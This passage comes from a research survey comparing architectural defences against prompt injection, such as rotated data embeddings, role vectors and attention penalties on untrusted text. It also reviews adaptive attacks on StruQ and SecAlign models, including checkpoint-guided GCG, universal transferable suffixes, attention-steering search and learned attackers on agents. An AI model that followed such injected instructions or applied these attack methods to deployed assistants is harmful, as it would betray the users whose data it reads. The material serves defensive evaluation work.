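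| Llama 2 13B | 15.8 | 16.3 | 3.0 | 54.6 | 54.9 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6 | 11.0 | 4.1 | 50.5 | 53.2 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3 | 19.2 | 14.5 | 50.2 | 38.8 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.2 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 45.3 | 54.3 | 7.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.1 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 24.3 | 55.8 | 10.8 |

On BIPIA-text, the average fell from 14.7% to 4.9% with ASIDE, and every model improved. This is the best evidence for the design, since the training contained nothing that resembled an attack. On StruQ-OOD, the average fell only from 45% to 36%. Qwen3 and Mistral account for nearly all of that gain, while the other four models stayed at about 50%. Qwen3's starting figure is also uncertain, because the three runs of its standard version had a standard deviation of 17 points.

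Zverev and colleagues describe ISE as almost indistinguishable from the standard version on these benchmarks, with a slight improvement on StruQ-OOD. But their figures for StruQ-OOD show a worse average attack success rate for ISE, 51% compared with 45% for the standard version. Most of that difference comes from Mistral, mainly from one attack that uses a fake completed answer. That attack succeeded 2% of the time against the standard Mistral and 98% of the time against the ISE version. Such a large swing is more evidence of how erratic these small fine-tuned models are than of what role vectors do.

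ASIDE helped less against direct injections. It lowered their average success rate by about nine percentage points in two password games, TensorTrust and Gandalf, by less than three on a third benchmark, and not at all on a fourth. Penman reports three defects in the TensorTrust test code that ASIDE uses, so the TensorTrust figure in particular may change.

### Following the role through the layers

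Changing the input helps only if later layers keep the difference. Zverev and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by training a linear classifier at each layer to tell from a token's hidden state whether the token came from the instruction or the data. They replaced the data in half of the examples with an instruction from elsewhere to stop the classifier from relying on wording.

In the standard version, the classifier needed several layers before it became reliable, which fits a model that has to work out the source from context. In ASIDE, it was 100% accurate from the input onwards and remained the most accurate in later layers. ISE also started at 100%, but its accuracy later dropped to roughly the standard version's level. Perfect accuracy at the input is expected for both designs because they encode the role there by construction. The difference in later layers suggests that the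 model absorbs a constant shift more easily than a rotation.

A model might also learn to reverse the rotation of the data vectors in its first few layers and then process them as usual. To check, the researchers gave the ASIDE and standard versions the same inputs and compared their hidden states at the last token, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The similarity rose from near 0 to 0.8 at layer 8, then fell to about 0.7. The similarity between ISE and the standard version passed 0.9. ASIDE evidently doesn't undo the rotation completely.

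Neither test shows that the role affects what the model does. In a further experiment, the researchers looked for a direction in the hidden states that represents "this is an instruction". In the standard version, 39% of the tokens in injected test instructions activated it, compared with 15% in ASIDE. But the non-instruction examples used to define ASIDE's direction were rotated, so the direction may partly detect the rotation, which would explain some of the reduction.

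The embedding swap gives better evidence because it changes the role without changing the text. The researchers ran the trained ASIDE model on 1,000 SEP examples with the test instruction in the data, then repeated the run with ordinary instruction embeddings for only the test instruction's tokens. The model executed nearly twice as many of the test instructions in the second run. Since the words and their positions were the same, the rotation must have been preventing the model from executing some of them.

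Even with the rotation gone, the model apparently still relied on other cues to avoid executing instructions in data, such as the special tokens around the data or the fact that the instruction had come first. ASIDE's scores for Llama 3.1 (83.1% on SEP, with a utility of 63%) imply that it executes roughly 11% of test instructions placed in data, assuming that few succeed there but fail among the instructions. Double that rate is still far below the 63% it executes among the instructions. The rotated embedding is one more cue that the model learns to weigh, and although an attacker can't forge it, the result is still a soft preference.

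### Why the two papers disagree about segment embeddings

Wu and colleagues found that role vectors gave clear protection even without attacks in the training data. The ASIDE comparison found next to none. Both tested Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned on versions of the same instruction dataset, with the same four attacks on the same number of inputs, so their results can be put side by side. These are the attack success rates for models with ISE, in percent, when the injection comes at the end of the data:

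| Attack | Wu and colleagues, plain-text delimiters | Wu and colleagues, reserved delimiters | ASIDE comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 32.7 | 24.0 | 26.9 |
| Instruction to ignore what came before | 38.9 | 29.8 | 33.2 |
| Instruction after a run of escape characters | 27.4 | 21.2 | 18.3 |
| Fake completed answer, then an instruction | 94.7 | 59.6 | 98.6 |

On the first three attacks, the results in the ASIDE comparison are within four points of those for Wu and colleagues' better version. Almost all of the disagreement comes from the attack that uses a fake completed answer.

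The likely reason is the prompt format. This attack imitates the headings that separate an instruction, its input and the response. Wu and colleagues' better version replaced those headings with reserved tokens. The ASIDE comparison put special tokens around each block but kept plain-text headings inside the blocks, and the attack copied them exactly. In that respect its ISE models resemble the version that Wu and colleagues found to be no better than an ordinary model. If this is right, the ASIDE comparison shows that role vectors fail when the attacker can also copy the format, not that they are useless. That is still a weakness, because the method's labels are supposed to make copying pointless. Rerunning the comparison without the plain-text headings would show whether the format is the reason.

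The training also differed. Zverev and colleagues tried several learning rates and kept the one with the lowest error on ordinary examples, while Wu and colleagues used only the highest rate in that range. This could matter more for ISE, which has to learn its role vectors, than for ASIDE, whose rotation is in place from the start. Neither difference explains ASIDE's lead on SEP, which has no forged headings, and the rotation's advantage there looks real.

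### Longer conversations and larger models

The six models in the ASIDE comparison and those in the ISE paper all have between 7 and 13 billion parameters. They started without any training in instruction precedence. Commercial assistants have had a great deal of it, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that role vectors add less once the training data includes attacks. Scale could matter in either direction. In the original SEP tests, the more capable model in a family tended to execute more of the instructions in its data, but GPT-4 gained the most from a prompt that explained which text was instructions and which was data.

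The benchmarks also don't test whether a model can still copy its data exactly, as an office assistant must when it quotes order numbers and bank details from an email. ASIDE changes all of its data embeddings at the first layer. Penman's method edits the hidden states of marked text at every layer except that one, because an edit there made the model worse at quoting the text.

Zverev and colleagues deliberately limited ASIDE to single-turn use because the roles are clear there. Wu and colleagues also trained on single turns, and their short test with follow-up questions measured answer quality without any attacks. In a longer conversation, text can move from one role to another. Suppose the office assistant quotes the injected sentence in its summary of the supplier's email. When the user asks a follow-up question, that sentence is in the stream twice, in the email and in the summary. The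 application can still label the email as data, but ASIDE has no label designed for the summary, so a developer would have to choose between treating it as an instruction and treating it as data. ISE has an output role, but it gives the same vector to everything the model writes, including the sentence copied from the email.

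## Role labels in every layer, in attention and in separate streams

ASIDE and segment embeddings change a token's vector once, before the first layer, and the difference can fade in later layers. Other proposals add the role label again in deeper layers, use it to steer attention, or give each source its own stream.

### A role vector in every layer

Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, give every layer its own set of role vectors. If xᵢⱼ is the hidden state of token i as it enters layer j, and rᵢ is the token's role label, the layer receives

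xᵢⱼ + Sⱼ[rᵢ]

where Sⱼ is a small table of learned vectors that belongs to layer j. One more table acts after the last layer. There are three roles: instructions (system and user together), data, and the model's response. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, this comes to 33 × 3 × 4,096, or about 0.4 million extra parameters, an increase of 0.005%.

In the office-assistant example, the word "Forward" in the supplier's email gets a vector marking it as data at the input and another at each later layer, so if one layer loses the distinction between data and instructions, the next one restores it. The idea is modeled on position encoding, which many current models also apply at every layer, not just at the input.

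The added vectors can also change where attention goes. Leaving normalisation aside, adding a vector s to a token's hidden state adds q·(Ws) to the dot product of its key with a query q, where W is the matrix that turns hidden states into keys. In principle, a layer could learn an s that lowers the attention scores of email tokens for queries used to find instructions, but not for queries used to find a delivery date. Kariyappa and Suh don't test whether their models learn this.

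Kariyappa and Suh made the vectors' starting values five times as large for Qwen2.5 as for Llama, because Qwen2.5's hidden states are much larger and the values that worked for Llama were too small.

They compared their method with reserved delimiters and with segment embeddings on three pretrained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained every version in the same two rounds, first on ordinary instructions and then on examples with injections. For fixed attacks, they used the four from the StruQ paper, with one attempt on each of 208 inputs. Every attack had a success rate of 1% or less against all three methods. These results don't show which method is best, because the attacks barely worked on undefended models either. Llama 3.1 8B followed 0.5–3.8% of them after the first round alone.

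This starting point is strangely low. Another study of the same base model, with nearly the same instruction data and the same four attacks, found rates of 21–94% for a model without defences. Kariyappa and Suh count only an exact phrase, including its exclamation mark, which may explain part of the gap. The three methods differ clearly only under an optimised attack.

On the SEP test, the per-layer vectors gave the highest separation scores for all three models. With direct preference optimisation, the method SecAlign uses, the models lost little or no performance. But with ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on general requests fell by 4.2%, and both it and Qwen2.5 executed fewer of the test instructions that they should have followed.

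This design removes one of the three kinds of sharing, the shared representation, at every layer. Anyone can still write the same words, and the email's tokens still feed into the same hidden states as the user's request.

### Role vectors that depend on context

In the other study, *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025) see a different weakness in segment embeddings: every word in a segment shifts by the same amount, whatever it means. They add two attention steps before the model's first layer. In the first, a mask limits each token to information from its own segment, so the email is summarised without reference to the request. The second is ordinary attention across all segments. The model then adds the result to the token's usual embedding and its segment embedding, multiplied by a learned constant. The extra steps increase the number of parameters by 1.67%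 and the response time by 3.9%.

Without attacks in the training data, the four fixed attacks succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B an average of 50.7% of the time with reserved delimiters, 33.4% with segment embeddings added, and 26.3% with the full method, which also adds the new steps. Most of the last improvement came from the attack that uses a fake completed answer, whose success rate fell from 61.5% to 38.0%. Adding attacks to the training data lowered the three averages to 15.4%, 3.1% and 1.7%. Segment embeddings lowered answer quality, but the new steps recovered most of the loss. The win rate against an older OpenAI model was 84.2% with delimiters, 78.6% with segment embeddings and 83.6% with the full method.

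The context steps have little effect by themselves, although they also receive the role labels. Adding them to a model with plain-text delimiters and no segment embeddings left the average success rate unchanged at 46.5%.

Ma and colleagues also built a harder test from conversations with tools. The last tool result describes the user's task as complete and the user as satisfied, then adds an instruction to print a certain word. Models trained on clean conversations printed the word in their final answer in 56.7% of 372 cases with delimiters, 57.5% with segment embeddings and 44.9% with the context steps. Reading the outputs by hand showed that the models fully carried out the injected instruction in only 70, 6 and 0 of these cases, respectively. In most of the others, the model had treated the injected sentence as data and repeated it, including the word.

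The count of zero did not hold when the same kind of injection asked for a fake email and the model had a tool for sending one. The success rates were then 98%, 81% and 56%.

Like segment embeddings, the method removes the shared representation only at the input. It doesn't reduce the shared computation, and its second step adds another place where the sources can mix.

### A penalty on attention to untrusted text

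Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, intervene in attention itself. Their design, the Provenance-Aware Transformer, sorts tokens into four "rings" by source:

| Ring | Source |
|---|---|
| 0 | The operator's system prompt |
| 1 | The model's own earlier output |
| 2 | The user's text, and other content the operator permits |
| 3 | Untrusted text from outside |

Each ring has a learned vector, a form of segment embedding, which the model multiplies by a learned scale α and adds to the token's embedding. The first layer normalises its input, so a fixed role vector has less effect if the token embeddings grow during training. Training can raise α, which starts at 0.1, to compensate.

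The main defence is a table B of 16 numbers, one for each pair of rings. When the model compares the query at position i with the key at position j, it adds the entry for their two rings to the score:

score = qᵢ·kⱼ/√n + B[rᵢ, rⱼ]

Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights as usual. At the start of the final training stage, B is zero except for two entries set to a large negative number, −δ. One applies when the model's own output attends to Ring 3, and the other applies when Ring 2 text attends to Ring 3. Without the second entry, a user message placed after the email could pick up the injection and pass it on. All layers and attention heads (the comparisons that run in parallel) share the table B, and training adjusts it.

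Suppose the penalty is −5, and the model's query compares one token of the user's request with one token of the email. Without the penalty the two have equal scores, so each gets half of the weight. With it, the email token's share is

e⁻⁵ / (1 + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.7%

If the supplier finds wording that raises the token's own score by 5, the penalty cancels and the share is 50% again, even though the supplier can't change the token's ring.

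A longer email also helps its supplier, because the weights of its tokens add up. At this penalty, about 148 email tokens together get as much weight as one equally relevant token from the request. If a 50-token request competes with a 500-token email, and all their scores are equal before the penalty, the email gets 91% of the weight without the penalty and 6% with it.

Wording can raise a token's attention score only so far, because normalisation and the weights limit the lengths of the query and key vectors. A large enough penalty could therefore exceed any advantage that a token can gain. Zhang and colleagues treat δ as a setting to tune and don't publish its value. But a larger penalty also affects everything else in the email. The delivery date and the injected command are both in Ring 3, so B applies the same number to both. If the assistant can still find the date, the date's tokens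 must be overcoming the penalty somewhere. The model may learn to let facts through and hold commands back, but it would be using its other weights to distinguish them.

Only an infinite penalty is a hard barrier, because e to the power of minus infinity is exactly zero. Language models already use one to stop tokens from attending to later tokens. If both negative entries in B were infinite, nothing in the email could reach the answer, so the assistant couldn't summarise it. Zhang and colleagues describe their finite table as a "physical-level separation", but mathematically it is a soft preference.

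The rings also leave two ways around the penalty. The table doesn't restrict Ring 0 text, on the assumption that the system prompt always comes before any untrusted text. That assumption fails if an application inserts another system message after the email. An injected sentence also changes role when the assistant quotes it in its summary, as with segment embeddings. The copy belongs to Ring 1, where the penalty doesn't apply.

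### Results with and without the penalty

Zhang and colleagues trained four models in two stages. The first used 105,000 ordinary examples, including conversations, school mathematics and code, to adapt the models to the new parts. Two extra loss terms, neither involving Ring 3, pushed the system and user vectors towards a right angle and made the system vector longer. The second stage used 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contained an injection.

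For comparison, they fine-tuned versions without any ring components. These are the success rates of fixed attacks for two of the four models, in percent:

| Test set | Llama 3 8B, original | Fine-tuned, no rings | Fine-tuned, rings | Mistral 7B, original | Fine-tuned, no rings | Fine-tuned, rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, held out from the training set | 32.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 43.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
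| PI-Attack | 21.3 | 2.3 | 0.03 | 43.6 | 17.8 | 0.03 |
| DataSentinel | 24.1 | 8.6 | 0 | 51.7 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Math-Tutor | 17.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 35.9 | 1.5 | 0 |

The rings made no difference on attacks like those in training, but they cut the attack success rate to almost zero on the three unfamiliar sets. The difference was largest for Mistral on PI-Attack. The DataSentinel figures are all multiples of 1/58, which suggests that the set has 58 attacks, so the 8.6% for Llama without rings is probably five successes.

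Zhang and colleagues then set the table B to zero in the finished models and changed nothing else. For Llama, attack success rose from 0.7% to 72% on SEP and from zero to 68% on Math-Tutor, far above the original model's 17%. The protection evidently came from the penalty, and the ring vectors alone offered little. However, these models had trained with the penalty in place, which gave them little pressure to learn another way to ignore an injection. A fairer test would train a model from the start with the ring vectors but without the penalty.

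To measure usefulness, a judge model compared answers to 805 general requests with those of the original model, so 50% means equal quality. Llama scored 48.8% with rings and 58.1% without. The smallest model, SmolLM2-360M, also scored about eight points lower with rings. Rings did not lower Qwen2.5's score, and Mistral did better with them (42.7%) than without (28.0%), though both versions were worse than the original. Skipping the broad first stage did much more damage, leaving all four models between 18% and 29%.

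These requests don't test the ability that the design puts at risk, which is using a retrieved document while the penalty applies to it.

### Which tokens get the untrusted label

The near-zero rates depend on where the label goes. To build an injection example for the second stage, Zhang and colleagues placed an instruction at a random point in a document, labelling the instruction Ring 3 and the surrounding document Ring 2. The matching harmless example had the same document without the instruction, and neither it nor the general conversations they mixed in contained Ring 3 text. In this stage, therefore, every Ring 3 token the model encountered belonged to an injection, and no example trained it to use one.

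For the office assistant, this would mean labelling the supplier's email as permitted text, except for the one sentence about forwarding files. An application can't do that, because it can identify the whole email as coming from outside but can't identify which sentence is the attack. If it could, it could delete that sentence and send the rest to an ordinary model.

The SEP test examples were built the same way as the training set, so they have the same labels. A program that deleted all Ring 3 text would score 0% on them and leave the genuine task intact. Zhang and colleagues don't state how they labelled the other three sets, but their description of a further test, on jailbreaks, suggests that they used the same approach. In that test they put the jailbreak in Ring 3, like "ordinary prompt injections", and the genuine task in other rings. Jailbreak success fell from 8–41% to zero on three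 models. But a real jailbreak usually comes from the user, whose words are in Ring 2.

If Ring 3 held only the injection in all of these tests, the comparison with the versions without rings is uneven. Both versions trained on the same examples, but only the ringed one received a label showing where each attack was. The difference on unfamiliar attacks may then come more from that label than from the architecture.

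The other possibility is that all the outside text in those three sets was in Ring 3. Two of the sets consist of classification tasks, such as deciding whether a message is spam. A model that could hardly read the message would rarely follow an instruction inside it, but it would also be bad at recognising spam. Zhang and colleagues don't report accuracy on the original tasks, so low attack success wouldn't show that the model was still useful.

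For real applications, they recommend the broad label, which puts all outside text that the operator doesn't trust in Ring 3. They acknowledge that this suppresses legitimate text in the same way as an injection. The office assistant's developer would have to choose between Ring 3, where the model may struggle to read the email, and Ring 2, where the penalty doesn't protect against an injection in it.

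A decisive experiment would label whole documents Ring 3, give the model tasks that depend on them, and report both attack success and accuracy as the penalty grows. Zhang and colleagues suggest other solutions, such as separate rings for trusted and untrusted documents, or a milder penalty combined with a detector that flags suspicious passages. Separate rings don't help with a supplier whose emails are both necessary and untrusted. A detector could help, but it classifies text by its content, so the barrier would again depend on a classification that an attacker can try to manipulate.

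The tests of per-layer role vectors and context steps don't have this problem, because in both studies the injection had the same label as the genuine data around it, as it would in an application. Their success rates therefore can't be ranked against those of the Provenance-Aware Transformer. That design gives tokens from different rings different vectors at the input, which reduces the computation they share but doesn't eliminate it.

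### A stream for each source

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single sequence with a table that has one column per role. At each step the model reads or writes up to one token in every column, so it can start summarizing an email while the email is still arriving. The design is largely meant to speed up responses, but Su and colleagues also expect it to improve security, because the column identifies the source and there are no role tokens between messages for an attacker to imitate.

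Inside the model, the columns are less separate than they look. Each stream has its own position counter, which starts at zero, and its own learned vector, which the model adds to the embedding of every token in that stream. That vector is a segment embedding. All streams use the same vocabulary and the same weights. In attention, a token at step t can draw on every token from earlier steps in every stream:

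stream h, step t attends to stream h′, step u, whenever u < t

The email's tokens therefore influence the answer much as they do in a standard model. However, the separate counters let system and user text occupy the same positions, so the model can't rely so easily on position to recognise the system role.

To test security, Su and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on ordinary instructions in the new format, and trained a second copy of each on the same data joined into one stream. Neither copy saw any attacks in training. There were streams for the system prompt, the user's input and the reply, with the attack in the user stream. These are the average success rates over three runs, in percent:

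| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B, one stream | Separate streams | Qwen3-4B, one stream | Separate streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, injection after the data | 76.0 | 42.2 | 80.7 | 41.9 |
| TensorTrust | 75.6 | 54.8 | 74.6 | 47.1 |
| Gandalf | 97.6 | 96.2 | 98.8 | 95.7 |

The drop in the success of StruQ attacks is large for models with no security training, and the models lost little ability to follow instructions. On a test of precise instructions, Qwen2.5-7B stayed within about a point of its single-stream copy. Qwen3-4B improved by eight to ten points under lenient scoring and hardly changed under strict scoring. But the StruQ attacks still worked about two times in five, and on Gandalf the streams made almost no difference. These results contradict Su and colleagues' claim that malicious user tokens "structurally cannot override system-level instructions".

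It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the separate streams. The experiment doesn't test a single stream with segment embeddings, which would distinguish the effect of the added vector from that of the new layout. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, segment embeddings alone cut the average success rate of the same four attacks from 50.7% to 33.4%. The models and formats differ, so the comparison is rough, but the added vector could account for a good part of the gain.

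The design could support more separation than the tested models have. Su and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter model in which some layers keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Those layers process each stream separately, so only the attention layers pass information between streams. They studied whether this model's reasoning is easier to monitor, but didn't test it against injections.

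They suggest one-way attention between streams, or partial isolation, for future work. With one-way attention, the office assistant could process the user's request without any influence from the email. The second negative entry in Zhang and colleagues' table is meant to have a similar effect. The stream that writes the summary would still have to attend to both the request and the email.

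## Adaptive attacks on precedence that was only trained

StruQ and SecAlign keep the standard architecture, so precedence in these models depends entirely on reserved role tokens and fine-tuning. Researchers have repeatedly attacked such models since 2024. These attacks test premise 4, that an attacker can search for text that outweighs the model's preference.

### A search that stalled

Chen and colleagues tested SecAlign against an attacker who had the model's weights and knew the user's instruction and the prompt format. They ran three optimised attacks on 208 inputs. The first was GCG, the second trains another language model to write suffixes, and the third optimises a single piece of text on hundreds of examples so that it also works on new ones. They counted an attack as successful if the model's answer began with a fixed word.

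Without a defence, the most effective of the three attacks succeeded on 89% of inputs for Mistral 7B Instruct and 97% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. StruQ's training cut these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign's cut them to 1% and 8%. SecAlign's training data contained only two kinds of simple, hand-written injection, because a single GCG search takes over 30 minutes and running thousands would have taken too long. The training evidently generalised to attacks quite unlike its examples.

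GCG quickly brought its loss, the negative log probability of the attacker's chosen output, close to zero against the undefended Llama 3 and the StruQ version. The search stalled against the SecAlign version, where its final loss was higher than its starting loss against the StruQ version. Chen and colleagues took their results as a hint that models "secure against prompt injections may be possible", even though classifiers have proved hard to secure.

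The search may have stalled because no text the attacker could write raises s(x), the log odds of following the injection, above zero, in which case Premise 4 is false for this model. Alternatively, such texts may exist, but GCG didn't find them. SecAlign's own tests can't distinguish between these explanations, but later attacks can.

### Other tasks and imitation delimiters

In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) objected that one request to print one word was too narrow a test. They tested the released StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct on seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, and on a separate set of multiple-choice questions. Each attack hides one task in the data for another and is scored from 0 to 1 on how well the model does the hidden task.

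They also adapted GCG to the two defences. Both defences delete reserved role tokens from untrusted data, so the adapted attack formats the hidden task with the ordinary tokens whose embeddings lie closest to the reserved ones. GCG then optimises the text in front of the task, with full access to the weights. These are the scores:

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Language tasks: hand-written attack | GCG | Adapted GCG | Multiple choice: hand-written attack | GCG | Adapted GCG |
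|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The hand-written attack ran on thousands of task pairs, but GCG is slow, so its results cover only 50 pairs of language tasks and 25 pairs of multiple-choice questions.

Imitation delimiters had little effect by themselves. When Jia and colleagues added them to the hand-written attack, its scores rose by 0.06 against StruQ and fell slightly against SecAlign. Near copies of StruQ's delimiters had also been weak in StruQ's own tests. They became useful when combined with a search, which could adjust the surrounding text until the model treated the imitation as real.

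The GCG scores probably overstate the danger to an assistant that calls tools. Five of the seven language tasks are classification tasks, where the attacker often has to force only a label, and the attack counts as a success whether or not the model followed the hidden instruction to produce it. On multiple-choice questions, the attacker can succeed by chance. The SecAlign model answers only 34% of these questions correctly when nobody attacks it. If each answer is one of four letters and the wrong answers are spread evenly, the model would give the attacker's letter about 22% of the time, so the hand-written attack's score of 0.14 is no evidence that the attack worked. Scores of 0.72 and 0.88 are far too high to be due to chance.

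Jia and colleagues also found that both defences made the models less capable. On the language tasks, the score for genuine requests fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign. Chen and colleagues had found no loss when they compared their models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

### An attack on attention

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, investigated why GCG performs poorly against SecAlign. They compared GCG with a version that chose its token substitutions at random instead of by gradient. Both versions began with the same starting text and ran for 500 rounds of 512 trials each. Across 50 inputs, and averaged over several starting texts, using gradients gave no advantage. A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change to an embedding, but swapping one token for another is a large change.

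This weakens the hopeful reading of SecAlign's results. If the gradients add nothing, GCG is a random search that keeps the best text it finds, and its failure is only weak evidence that no successful text exists.

Pandya and colleagues therefore started the search with an easier goal. A model that received only the injected instruction would follow it, so their attack, ASTRA, first looks for tokens that shift attention from the rest of the stream to that instruction. It gives the most weight to the attention heads that most affect the target output. GCG then starts from these tokens. The attacker has the model's weights and knows the whole prompt, including the user's request, which the supplier in the office-assistant example wouldn't know.

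They tested ASTRA and GCG on the SecAlign models with a growing allowance of optimised tokens, placed before and after the injected instruction. The table gives the share of 40 inputs on which each attack succeeded after 500 rounds, in percent:

| Tokens before + after | Llama 3 8B: GCG | ASTRA | Mistral 7B: GCG | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 20 | 12.5 | 20.0 | 32.5 | 75.0 |
| 5 + 20 | 32.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
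| 10 + 20 | 35.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| 15 + 20 | 45.0 | 72.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 |

With 40 inputs, a rate near 50% could be off by about 15 points, but the upward trend appears in all four columns. An email has room for far more than 35 tokens. Llama's rate jumps most with the first five extra tokens, which are also the first the attacker may put before the instruction. The new position may therefore matter as much as the length. A run with 25 tokens after the instruction and none before it would show how much the position matters.

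Plain GCG with 20 tokens succeeded on 32.5% of inputs for Mistral, whereas no attack in SecAlign's own tests on that model exceeded 1%. The starting text may account for part of this gap, since Pandya and colleagues found that the outcome of a single run depends heavily on it.

StruQ was easier to break. GCG alone succeeded on 28 of 40 inputs against its Mistral model and 23 of 40 against its Llama model. ASTRA then succeeded on 10 of the 12 remaining inputs for Mistral and 8 of the 17 remaining for Llama.

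Pandya and colleagues propose judging a defence by how slowly attack success rises with the attacker's budget. By that standard, neither SecAlign model does well at first, although the attacks' average loss levels off as the token budget grows.

### Through the training checkpoints

The clearest evidence about the stalled search comes from *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025). Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in small steps, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. An early checkpoint is nearly as vulnerable as the undefended model, so Yang and colleagues first find a suffix that works there. They use that suffix as the starting point for a search on the next checkpoint, and continue until they reach the finished model. Because neighbouring checkpoints are similar, each search starts close to a suffix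 that works.

The checkpoint attack was tested on StruQ and SecAlign versions of three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 50 inputs for each. Its highest success rates were 100% against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign. Standard GCG, which starts from a row of exclamation marks and attacks only the finished model, succeeded on 6% of inputs for the SecAlign version of Llama 3 8B. Giving it as many total steps as the checkpoint attack raised this only slightly. Using checkpoints also raised the success rate of BEAST, a different search method, from 0% to 80%.

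Both attacks had the same number of steps, so effort alone doesn't explain the difference. Some texts did work against the finished model, but GCG couldn't reach them from its usual starting point. This is established for SecAlign models of this size, at least when the attacker only has to force one word. On 20 examples from the SEP dataset, each with a different instruction and target phrase, the checkpoint attack still succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 15% for ordinary GCG.

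Outsiders don't have a developer's checkpoints, but if both the original and the defended model are available for download, they can make substitutes by averaging the two sets of weights in different proportions. Yang and colleagues made 51 such blends, and their attack succeeded on 18 of 20 inputs. It took an average of 1,205 steps, about 2.4 times the 500 steps of a standard GCG run.

A supplier needs a universal suffix, one that works whatever the user has asked, because the supplier doesn't know the user's request when sending the email. They optimised a suffix on ten inputs, and it worked in a single try on 75.3% of 198 others against the SecAlign version of Llama 3, while GCG's best suffix worked on none. If the supplier sent that suffix to five users and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.247⁵, or 99.9%.

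The same suffix also worked on a model that Yang and colleagues had not trained. Chen and colleagues later built Meta SecAlign, a set of Llama models trained with an improved version of SecAlign's method, which Meta released publicly. The suffix, copied unchanged into the input data of the 8-billion-parameter version, succeeded on 63.9% of inputs without any access to that model's weights. After five more optimisation steps on the target, it succeeded on 78.3% of held-out inputs. Ordinary GCG failed on the same target after 5,000 steps. Suffixes from the Mistral and Qwen models didn't transfer at all, so the attacker needs a model closely related to the target to optimise the suffix on.

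### Attacks on agents

In the experiments above, the attacker mostly wanted the model to output one word or a short phrase. Nasr and colleagues attacked Meta SecAlign in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for an agent that uses tools. There the attacker, whose text arrives in a tool's output, instead has to make the agent take an unwanted action, such as sending a message. Fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. A search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the injected text, building on the highest-scoring versions, succeeded 96% of the time.

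The 2% is the success rate of attack texts written in advance, while the 96% is the share of cases in which a search with feedback eventually found an injection that worked. Nasr and colleagues deliberately didn't study how hard each defence was to break, so their result shows that a well-resourced attacker can find successful injections, but not how much effort that takes.

An attacker model trained with reinforcement learning against StruQ succeeded in every case tested. Most of its attacks imitated instructions from the system. The reserved role tokens worked as intended, since the attacker never forged one, but the defended model followed ordinary words written in an official style. This fits the probe results of Ye and colleagues, in which style outweighed tags.

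The study tested twelve defences, including Meta SecAlign and StruQ. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, is the only other one that changes the model's training. The rest add wording to the prompt, filter inputs with a separate detector, or include a hidden test that an injection should disrupt. The attack success rate exceeded 90% against most of the twelve. Among the detectors, PIGuard had the lowest rate, at 71%.

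Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with over 500 human participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search. One success among hundreds of people was enough, which is a fair picture of a public assistant because anyone can attack it.

Automated attackers have improved since. *PISmith* (2026) describes another attacker trained by reinforcement learning. It trained on only 100 question-answering examples, with the 8-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign as its target. On average over 13 benchmarks, 12 of which it had not trained on, the attacker succeeded 87% of the time with one try and 100% with ten. Three search methods succeeded between 11% and 21% of the time with one try.

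In the study, an earlier learned attacker, RL-Hammer, succeeded an average of 48% of the time with one try and 70% with ten. If tries were independent and every case equally hard, at least one of ten would succeed 1 − 0.52¹⁰, or 99.9%, of the time. Some cases resisted nearly every attempt, and on some of the harder benchmarks RL-Hammer succeeded only 4% of the time in ten tries. An operator therefore can't estimate the risk from 1,000 attempts by extrapolating from one. A plateau at 70% may also reflect the limits of one attacker, since *PISmith*'s attacker broke the cases that RL-Hammer couldn't.

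Attacks have also succeeded against larger models trained in the same way. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed new algorithms for finding adversarial suffixes by testing them on small, unrelated models with random target words. The best one made the 70-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign output a fixed word on 100% of inputs, compared with 82% for the best existing algorithm after careful tuning. The agents had not designed these algorithms for prompt injection or for this defence, which makes it hard for a defender to prepare for specific methods.

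### Commercial models

Evidence on closed models is thinner, because outsiders can't compute gradients on them or practise on their checkpoints, and it depends heavily on the set-up. OpenAI says it trained GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, to follow an instruction hierarchy. When Chen and colleagues placed an injection in a tool's output telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, the attack succeeded 1% of the time. Jia and colleagues used a fixed attack that combined several such tricks, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.68 on the hidden language tasks and 0.75 on the hidden multiple-choice questions. It scored 0.71 and 0.73 on genuine requests, so it did the attacker's tasks about as well as the user's.

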